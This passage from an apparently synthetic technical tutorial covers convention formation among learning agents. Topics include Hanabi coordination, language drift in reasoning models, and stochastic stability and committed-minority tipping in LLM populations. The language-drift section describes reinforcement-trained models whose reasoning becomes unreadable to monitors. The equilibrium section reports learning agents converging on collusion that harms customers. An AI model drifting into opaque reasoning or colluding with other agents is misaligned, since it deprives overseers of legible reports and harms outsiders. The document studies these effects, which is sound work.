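| Cloning, then self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Cloning alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

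Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, beat every method that learned from the small dataset in two-player Hanabi. No three-player version was available to test. With the full dataset, the best response to a cloned policy scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, so the shortage of data was a large part of the problem. Half an hour of driving data may be more useful because agents have fewer conventions to learn from it, whereas the Hanabi community has many rules for hints, each of which applies only in certain situations.

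People can also write their conventions down and give them to a language model. A written description raised the two-player score of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, from 5.43 to 9.91 but made little difference with three players. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other models.

The proxies are a substitute for people, and *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that the scores AI agents get with each other need not predict how well an agent will work with humans. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used human partners. Two agents trained with human data scored higher than expert players when both the agents and the experts played with a varied group of strangers. The experts seemed to do better than the agents when the partner was another expert, though there were few games in each group.

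### Language drift

Language is a convention that agents can lose during training, even if they start with it. Two agents that exchange English messages to complete a task would still succeed if both swapped the meanings of "left" and "right". The reward doesn't penalise such changes, so messages can move away from ordinary usage, which researchers call language drift.

Work on the problem began with small dialogue and translation systems. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that rewarding messages for being likely under a language model helped preserve their grammar but not their meaning, and that also tying the messages to images helped preserve meaning. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate samples of the copy's output.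 This reduced drift and improved task performance.

Large language models now often train with verifiable rewards, which means that a program checks the final answer. The model writes out its reasoning first, but nothing rewards it for making that reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the average KL divergence from people's distribution of reasoning and answers to the model's. They prove three theorems:

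1. Training with verifiable rewards can lead to unlimited drift without lowering the expected reward.
2. Supervised training on a fixed distribution of examples has a finite limit on drift.
3. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher expected reward.

The proofs assume that vocabulary and text length are finite, that people and models give every possible text positive probability, and that the answers in the training task are not all equally likely. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

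The third theorem follows because the reward is highest when the model always gives the most likely correct answer, while people sometimes give other answers. Suppose people answer a question with sound reasoning 90% of the time and make a certain mistake 10% of the time. A model that uses the same reasoning but makes the mistake only 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14, even though a person could have written everything it writes. If it makes the mistake 0.1% of the time, the drift is 0.37, and the drift grows without limit as the mistake rate approaches zero.

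The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readable reasoning reduces reward. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers. They argue that this still counts, because a model that writes mistaken reasoning and then gives the correct answer must be using the words differently. That argument doesn't apply to a model that replaces the mistaken reasoning with sound reasoning. The theorem also doesn't show how much a given limit would reduce reward in practice, and the experiments didn't test this.

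The experiments compared training with verifiable rewards to supervised training on school mathematics problems, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds for each combination. To measure readability, the researchers showed three other language models part of a model's reasoning, without the question, and had them guess its answer. Relative to supervised training, training with verifiable rewards changed readability by −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen, on a summary measure where zero means no difference. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

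Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma could solve only 8% and 3%. Three small models are too few to rule out other explanations. Llama and Gemma models trained with verifiable rewards from different seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than supervised models. This resembles the cross-play failures of agents that each invent their own code, so a model with the same training may not be a reliable monitor.

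### Teaching models to form conventions with a partner

People also share a way of forming new conventions. Two people who keep discussing the same object usually shorten its description and then stick to the short version. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) tests whether language models do this too.

In the game, a speaker described one of four everyday items without using its name, and a listener had to pick it out. Each item came up six times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all failed to settle on short descriptions. They often made their messages longer and introduced new words for the same item. Prompting them to be efficient didn't work well either.

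The researchers then trained Gemma and Llama on pairs of continuations taken from 2,000 television scripts. In about 11,000 pairs, the preferred continuation used the shorter phrase a character said later, and the other repeated the long first description. In about 10,000 more, the preferred continuation gave the full description at first mention, so that the models wouldn't shorten it before their partner knew what they meant. The models also learned to write a marker before mentioning something again.

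From the first round to the sixth, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter, falling from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's became 14% shorter. Both models also reused their wording more consistently, and the listener, which was another language model in the main tests, became more accurate. People still did better, ending at 17.3 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5% of human games with the least consistent wording, because the researchers thought those players had misunderstood the instructions.

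The training also carried over to answering questions about documents. The trained Llama used a shorter repeated reference than the original model in 135 of 481 cases and a longer one in 46. Most of the rest were ties.

### Training against a fixed model of the person

An assistant and a simulated person trained together can develop a private code, as agents in self-play do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, avoid this by building a model of the person first and freezing it while the assistant trains. Their task is an assistance game in Minecraft, in which only the person knows which house to build.

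Some of the human models learned only from the reward for building, others cloned 18 recorded sessions with five people, and a third kind used the cloned policy to guide a search for good actions. The table shows each main version's error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) and how much of a house it finished in ten minutes.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished |
|---|---|---|
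| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Actual people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built too efficiently to resemble people, and assistants trained with them did worst across all the human models. The cloning models predicted people's actions best but built too slowly. Adding planning brought their speed close to real people's with little loss of accuracy, so the researchers chose this version.

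The assistant learned to predict the house and the person's next action, then used these predictions to plan. With the chosen human model, it built about 26% of the house, and the simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. When a person removed one wrong block, the assistant sometimes learned from the correction and removed other wrong blocks too. This is encouraging evidence that a fixed model can prepare an assistant for real people, though the study was small and covered only one task.

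### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

Training on demonstrations as well as reward suits games that have a few clearly different conventions, where the group being observed consistently follows one of them. The designer should keep some observations out of training to test the agent. If the agent reproduces the actions it trained on but not the held-out ones, or if agents from separate runs on the same data fail when paired in cross-play, the data wasn't enough to single out one convention.

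A reference penalty is better when the convention covers many situations and there is enough data to clone a usable policy. If self-play scores rise while the agent gets worse at predicting people, the penalty is too weak. If the agent predicts people well but keeps making the cloned policy's mistakes, either the penalty is too strong or the cloned policy is too poor. The same checks apply to language models, where the warning sign is that accuracy improves but outside readers can no longer follow the reasoning.

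A fixed human model makes sense when the designer trains only the assistant and expects people to keep their present habits. The sign of failure is that the assistant scores high with that model but much lower with real people, or with a second human model built from different data. An assistant can also fail later if people change their behaviour in response to it, because the fixed model never adapted to the assistant during training.

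## Testing whether the convention lasts

To find out whether a group will keep the intended convention, the designer has to disturb the convention and see whether the agents return to it. The success rate at the end of training doesn't show this.

### Small disturbances

An equilibrium is locally stable under a learning rule if agents return to it after a small enough disturbance. Both conventions in the stag hunt are locally stable. Under plain gradient learning, two agents who always hunt stag recover if a disturbance lowers each agent's probability of hunting stag to 80%, but learn to hunt hare if it lowers that probability to 70%. Two agents who always hunt hare recover even if a disturbance raises each agent's probability of hunting stag to 70%.

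Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, prove a guarantee of this local kind. They call an equilibrium π* stable if every other combination of policies π close to it satisfies

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0,

where v again stacks the agents' gradients. This is a weaker form of the condition that defines the certified attraction region. Around every stable equilibrium there is then a neighbourhood from which agents converge to it with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer can make δ as small as desired by using small enough steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

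The theorem allows for noisy gradients, including those that agents estimate from their own rewards. This noise keeps the probability below 1, because an unlucky series of estimates can carry the agents out of the equilibrium's basin no matter how close to the equilibrium they start, and they may never return. The theorem doesn't cover pushes that take the agents outside the neighbourhood, so a convention can meet the theorem's conditions and still collapse after a moderate disturbance.

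The shrinking steps average out the noise but slow recovery from a late disturbance, which also limits how far the theorem applies to agents that keep learning after deployment. For agents that estimate gradients from their own rewards, Giannou and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stronger stability condition, the typical distance to the equilibrium falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of episodes. At that rate, halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes. For deterministic equilibria, such as both conventions in the stag hunt, they prove much faster convergence under a modified rule. Agents add up all their past gradient steps and play the valid policy nearest to the total. From suitable starting points, the agents then reach the equilibrium exactly, with high probability, after a finite number of episodes.

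### Rare errors

Agents that sometimes err disturb a convention often but slightly, and occasionally several of them err at once. Suppose 20 agents play the stag hunt. In each round, every agent chooses the best reply to what the other 19 did in the previous round, except that with a small probability ε it chooses the other action by mistake. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than 75% of the others hunt stag.

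If all 20 agents hunt stag, the group recovers from four errors in one round because every agent still sees at least 15 of the other 19 (79%) hunting stag. After five errors, the 15 agents still hunting stag each see only 14 others doing so (74%), so they switch to hare, and the other five soon do too. If all 20 hunt hare, moving them to stag takes 16 errors in one round, because every agent, including those that erred, must see at least 15 others hunting stag.

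When ε is small, 16 errors in one round are far rarer than five, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend in it does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero. Here only hunting hare is stochastically stable, although both conventions are locally stable.

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium does worse. They found that rare errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) similarly found that agents who know only part of what others have done typically play one equilibrium almost all the time when their mistakes are very rare.

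Young's general theorem also covers games with more than two conventions, and Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) set out the calculation in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The resistance of a move between two outcomes measures how unlikely the move is when errors are rare. Here, it is the number of errors the move needs. An outcome is scored by drawing arrows between outcomes so that every other outcome has exactly one path to it, then adding up the arrows' resistances. The lowest total from any such drawing is the outcome's stochastic potential, and the outcomes with the lowest potential are stochastically stable. For the two conventions in the stag hunt, each drawing has a single arrow, so the potential is 5 for hare, the number of errors needed to move there from stag, and 16 for stag, the number needed to move back.

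### How long the wait is

A convention that is not stochastically stable can still last a very long time. In the example, the population leaves the stag convention as soon as a single round has enough errors, so the average time until it leaves can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Agents | Error rate | Errors needed | Average wait before leaving stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5 | 23 rounds |
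| 20 | 5% | 5 | 390 rounds |
| 20 | 1% | 5 | 730,000 rounds |
| 40 | 5% | 10 | 48,000 rounds |
| 100 | 5% | 25 | 55 billion rounds |

With 20 agents and an error rate of 5%, leaving hare would take about 160 quadrillion rounds. Larger populations are therefore much better at keeping a convention, although separate learners with random starts are less likely to reach stag as their number grows. A large group that starts out hunting stag may keep doing so for the whole life of the system, and one stuck at hare will not escape by accident.

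These waits are calculated for agents that err independently. Agents that share a network, a software update or a prompt can all err at once. One faulty update that reaches a quarter of the population is enough to end the stag convention.

The prediction also depends on how agents compare the actions. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* (Miękisz, 2019) reviews a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each agent plays one random partner per round, and the action with the higher average payoff in that round spreads. If two of the 20 agents hunt stag by mistake and are paired with each other, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, so hunting stag spreads. Two errors can then end the hare convention, while ending the stag convention still takes about five, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one in this model.

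However, Miękisz proved that this reverses in a large population when agents revise one at a time. At any fixed low error rate, a large enough population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Many agents are then hunting stag by mistake at any moment, and most of them meet hare hunters. A designer whose agents err at a fixed rate may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a result about vanishing errors.

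### Rules that favour the better convention

Counting the errors needed to leave each convention shows which one lasts longer only if errors are equally likely under both. Suppose the 20 agents explore 30% of the time while most hunt hare, but only 1% of the time while most hunt stag. The population then takes about 180,000 rounds on average to leave hare and 730,000 to leave stag, so it spends about 80% of its time at stag. Several learning rules use this idea by making the amount of randomness depend on the payoffs.

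In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action while the others repeat theirs. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the action's payoff against the others' current actions and T is a temperature. Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore less likely.

The long-run behaviour of log-linear learning is known for potential games. In these games, whenever one agent alone switches action, a single function φ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The long-run share of time agents spend at each joint action is proportional to exp(φ/T). When agents share a reward, φ is that reward, so they spend the most time at the best joint action. In the climbing game at T = 1, they would spend about 97% of their time at the joint action with a payoff of 11.

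Log-linear learning doesn't help in the stag hunt, where the potential φ is 1 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. At T = 0.5, two agents spend about 98% of their time at hare. Miękisz notes that in two-player games with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the higher potential. A designer can make the agents favor stag by giving each of them the pair's combined reward. The potential is then 8 for stag, 6 for hare and 3 for a mismatch, and the agents spend about 98% of their time at stag.

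Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their method estimates the total future reward of each joint action in each situation and applies the chosen rule to those estimates as if they were the payoffs of a one-round game. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the stochastically stable policies of the longer task have the property for which the designer chose the rule.

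One of the rules gives each agent a mood, content or discontent. A discontent agent acts at random. A content agent repeats its last action, except with a very small probability, and stays content as long as no agent changes its action. In all other cases, an agent ends the round content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise ends it discontent.

In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives r = 1 for hunting stag together and 0.75 for hunting hare. With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents who hunt stag together are certain to both become content, but if they both hunt hare, the probability that both become content is only 10%. The stochastically stable outcomes of this rule have the highest total payoff, even if they are not equilibria. The rule would select cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but a partner using another rule could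 exploit the agents.

### Exploring more when rewards are low

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse value-dependent exploration. Each agent holds a belief about the others' policies and plays a best reply to it, with a bonus for randomness. All agents keep their policies fixed for a period of play. At the end, each agent may test whether its belief fits what it observed, and if the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability

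ξ^f(V),

where V is the reward the agent expects under its belief, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01 and f(V) = V, an agent that expects 3 from hunting hare explores with probability one in a million. An agent that expects 4 from hunting stag explores with probability one in 100 million.

Wang and Wu prove that, with suitable settings, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the agents is as high as possible. The worst-off agent matters most because it explores most and so is most likely to upset the outcome. For example, the rule selects an equilibrium that gives two agents rewards of 2 each over one that gives them 5 and 1, despite the lower total. A designer can also favour some agents by giving them a function f that makes them explore more than others at the same reward.

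The best lasting outcome for the agents may harm everyone else. Wang and Wu apply the rule to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms interact repeatedly and base their choices on a limited record of the past. If they are patient enough, remember enough and monitor each other accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more profit than ordinary competition would. When the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The exploration rule alone makes collusion last, even if nobody programs the firms to maximise their joint profit.

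A designer who scores conventions only by the agents' rewards would count this as a success, so the criterion for the intended convention should include effects on customers and other outsiders.

### Mixed attitudes to risk

Stag is easier to reach and lasts longer when the learners are risk-seeking. With the optimistic formula given earlier and λ = 1, an agent prefers stag when about 36% of the others hunt it. In the population of 20, it then takes seven errors to move from hare to stag and 14 to move back, so stag becomes the stochastically stable convention.

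A population with mixed attitudes to risk can get stuck in a state worse than either convention. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example using a stag hunt in which an agent that hunts hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner also hunts hare. The 30% of agents who are risk-seeking hunt stag if more than about 2% of the population does, while the other 70% are risk-averse and hunt stag only if more than about 88% does. Once the risk-seekers are hunting stag and the rest are hunting hare, neither group has a reason to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag.

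Mohammadi and colleagues work out when such a split is the only stochastically stable state. Their remedy is to make some agents more risk-seeking, but the planner has to change enough agents and change each of them by enough. Changing more agents can't make up for changing each too little, or vice versa. If a designer controls only part of a population, a partial intervention may therefore produce the split instead of the better convention.

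### The objection of slow convergence

Stochastic stability describes behaviour over unlimited time, but real systems run for a limited time. In the climbing game, agents that have settled on the payoff of 7 must pass through a payoff of 0 to reach 11. Jaleel and Shamma (2018) explain in *Path to Stochastic Stability* that crossing such a barrier takes time of the order of e^(H/T), where H is the barrier's height and T is the level of noise in the agents' choices.

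Here H is 7, so at T = 1 the wait to reach the better convention is on the order of 1,100 revisions. Halving the temperature reduces the noise and raises the long-run share of time at the best outcome from 97.3% to 99.96%, but it also lengthens the wait to about 1.2 million revisions.

Once the agents reach the intended convention, the delay helps keep them there. Leaving this convention, with its payoff of 11, requires crossing a barrier of 11, which takes on the order of 60,000 revisions at T = 1. A designer can train at a high temperature to find the better convention and then lower the temperature to make that convention last, but lowering it too early can trap agents at the worse one.

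Rules with the same long-run outcome may also take different paths to it. Jaleel and Shamma compare log-linear learning with Metropolis learning, in which an agent considers one alternative action at random. It switches if the payoff would be at least as high, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−loss/T). In the long run, the share of time agents spend at each joint action is the same under both rules. Log-linear agents compare all their actions, but this doesn't guarantee that they reach the best outcome sooner. A designer therefore has to measure behaviour over the period the system will run.

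### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can form conventions without any change to their weights, because each agent reads a record of its recent interactions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a larger population.

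Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters, Q and M. The agents chose M 51% of the time in their first interaction, 49% in their second and 56% in their third. The bias toward M came from how they responded to earlier interactions. After failing with M and then Q, agents returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they returned to Q only 45% of the time.

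Successive interactions amplified this small asymmetry into a group-wide preference, which the researchers call a collective bias. A designer can't detect it by asking a single agent to choose, so tests have to include the group and its history.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly populations held to a convention. They started with agents that remembered only successful uses of one letter and added a minority that always used the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that overturns the convention. The researchers counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions succeeded after the minority joined, and they set a limit of 30 rounds for most models.

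The stag hunt shows why the critical mass depends on the direction of change. Among 20 agents who play best replies, five committed hare hunters (25%) are enough to end the stag convention, but ending the hare convention takes 15 committed stag hunters (75%).

In the naming game the payoffs are symmetric, but collective bias has a similar effect. Letters that tended to win from a fresh start were also harder to displace. The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Experiments with people have put the critical mass at about 25%, but a designer can't assume the same figure for language models.

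In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models. In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents out of 24 completely replaced the convention within 162 interactions, by which point agents had taken part in an average of about 13 interactions each. Because this is a single run, it shows that a convention can be replaced this quickly but not how often that happens.

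For seven of the twelve models, the benchmark estimated a critical mass, the smallest tested minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. It was 20% for two models and 30% or more for the other five. The true thresholds may be somewhat lower, since only some minority sizes were tested. In two other models, even a minority of 40% failed to overturn the convention. Two models never formed a convention, and one was not included in this test. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the thresholds may not hold for stronger models.

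### Have the models read the experiment?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the naming-game results could reflect data leakage. The models may have read about such games during training, recognised this one and reproduced the known result. A model identified the game as a coordination game when asked directly, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep whichever name last succeeded.

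In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models treated their partners as a single player. If every agent had stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names, and the population would not have agreed on one. They also argue that models following a remembered script would not abandon an established convention, with or without pressure from a committed minority.

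The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reciting a fixed outcome, but training may still have taught them useful habits, such as repeating a success and switching after a failure. Those habits could produce agreement in a new population even if no model had memorised the experiment.

Bin Tareaf found a more specific problem in the new benchmark, which showed all the agents the names in the same order. Six models formed a convention as early as the test could detect one. In the five for which full records survived, the agents agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list.

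When each agent received the list of names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth reached agreement in only two of three runs. The agents had therefore relied partly on the order of the list, but many also shared a preference for a particular name. Flint Ashery and colleagues had randomised the order in their experiments, so list position can't explain their results.

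A convention may depend on an incidental feature of the prompt. In the benchmark, Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the agents' persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was presented as a table. Tests of whether a convention lasts should therefore vary the prompt's wording and layout while keeping the task the same.

### Connections and indirect routes

The experiments so far let any two agents meet, but deployed agents often interact with a fixed set of contacts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated large networks of agents using behaviour extracted from four language models. Sparse networks mostly slowed agreement, but in some cases they enabled it where a fully mixed population had failed to agree.

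The critical mass depended strongly on the committed agents' positions in the network. It was smallest when they held the best-connected positions and largest when they held the least-connected ones. For most of the models, a convention was also easier to overturn in a network than in a fully mixed population. A designer who tests only random pairings may therefore overestimate how robust a convention is.

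A convention may also resist one alternative but not another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the critical mass, the size of minority needed to replace a convention, depends on both conventions, the direction of change and the size of the population. Sometimes a minority too small to replace a convention directly could first move the population to an intermediate convention and then to its target. Such routes were rare, but a test against a single alternative would miss them.

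Whether a committed minority can change a convention depends on how long it has as well as how large it is. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that copy the majority around them. When the committed agents could move through the network, they eventually converted the whole population in many settings. In such a system, the critical mass measured in a short test is mainly the size a minority needs to succeed within that time.

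### A test procedure

The designer should save a copy of each run that reached the intended convention. Before testing, the designer needs to define what counts as a return to the convention, such as following it in 95% of interactions over a set period, and choose a time limit that reflects how long the system will be in use. Each of the following tests should start from a fresh copy.

1. Continue training without any disturbance, using the learning rate and exploration planned for deployment. This shows whether the convention fades by itself and provides a baseline for the other tests.
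2. Perturb the agents' policies by moving them part of the way towards another convention. Increase the size of the push, and the number of agents affected, until about half of the runs fail to return.
3. Replace members with untrained agents and with agents that follow another convention, first one at a time and then several at once.
4. Add committed dissenters in increasing numbers. Vary the convention they promote and their position in the network, then remove them and see whether the group recovers.

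Whether a convention survives can depend on how quickly members are replaced as well as how many. Suppose newcomers to the population of 20 stag hunters each hunt hare in their first round and then play best replies. The population can replace all 20 members one at a time without losing the convention, but replacing five in the same round ends it. Replacing several members at once therefore tests how many replacements a convention can survive in one round, while the newcomer test for signalling agents shows whether a group shares one code.

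For each test, the designer should record the share of runs that return to the convention, with a Wilson interval, and the time they take. Runs that have not returned by the time limit should count as taking longer than the limit. If the designer leaves them out, a convention that usually collapses but sometimes recovers fast will look robust. When more than half of the runs return, the designer can still compute the median time, though not the average.

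If recovery slows sharply as the pushes get bigger, a slightly bigger push may end the convention. Under plain gradient learning, for example, two stag hunters pushed down to a 75.5% chance of hunting stag take about 2.4 times as long to recover as two pushed down to 80%.

Failures from rare errors may take too long to observe, but a designer can test at higher error rates and extrapolate. The population of 20 takes an average of 23 rounds to leave stag at an error rate of 10% and 390 rounds at 5%. Extrapolating to 1% gives about 270,000 rounds, while the true average is 730,000, so the estimate is rough but cautious here. It would greatly overstate the wait if errors were independent in the test but occurred together after deployment.

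If the agents are meant to share the convention with people or other companies' agents, the designer should also repeat the original tests with those partners after each disturbance, because changes such as language drift may not show up in the group's own rewards.
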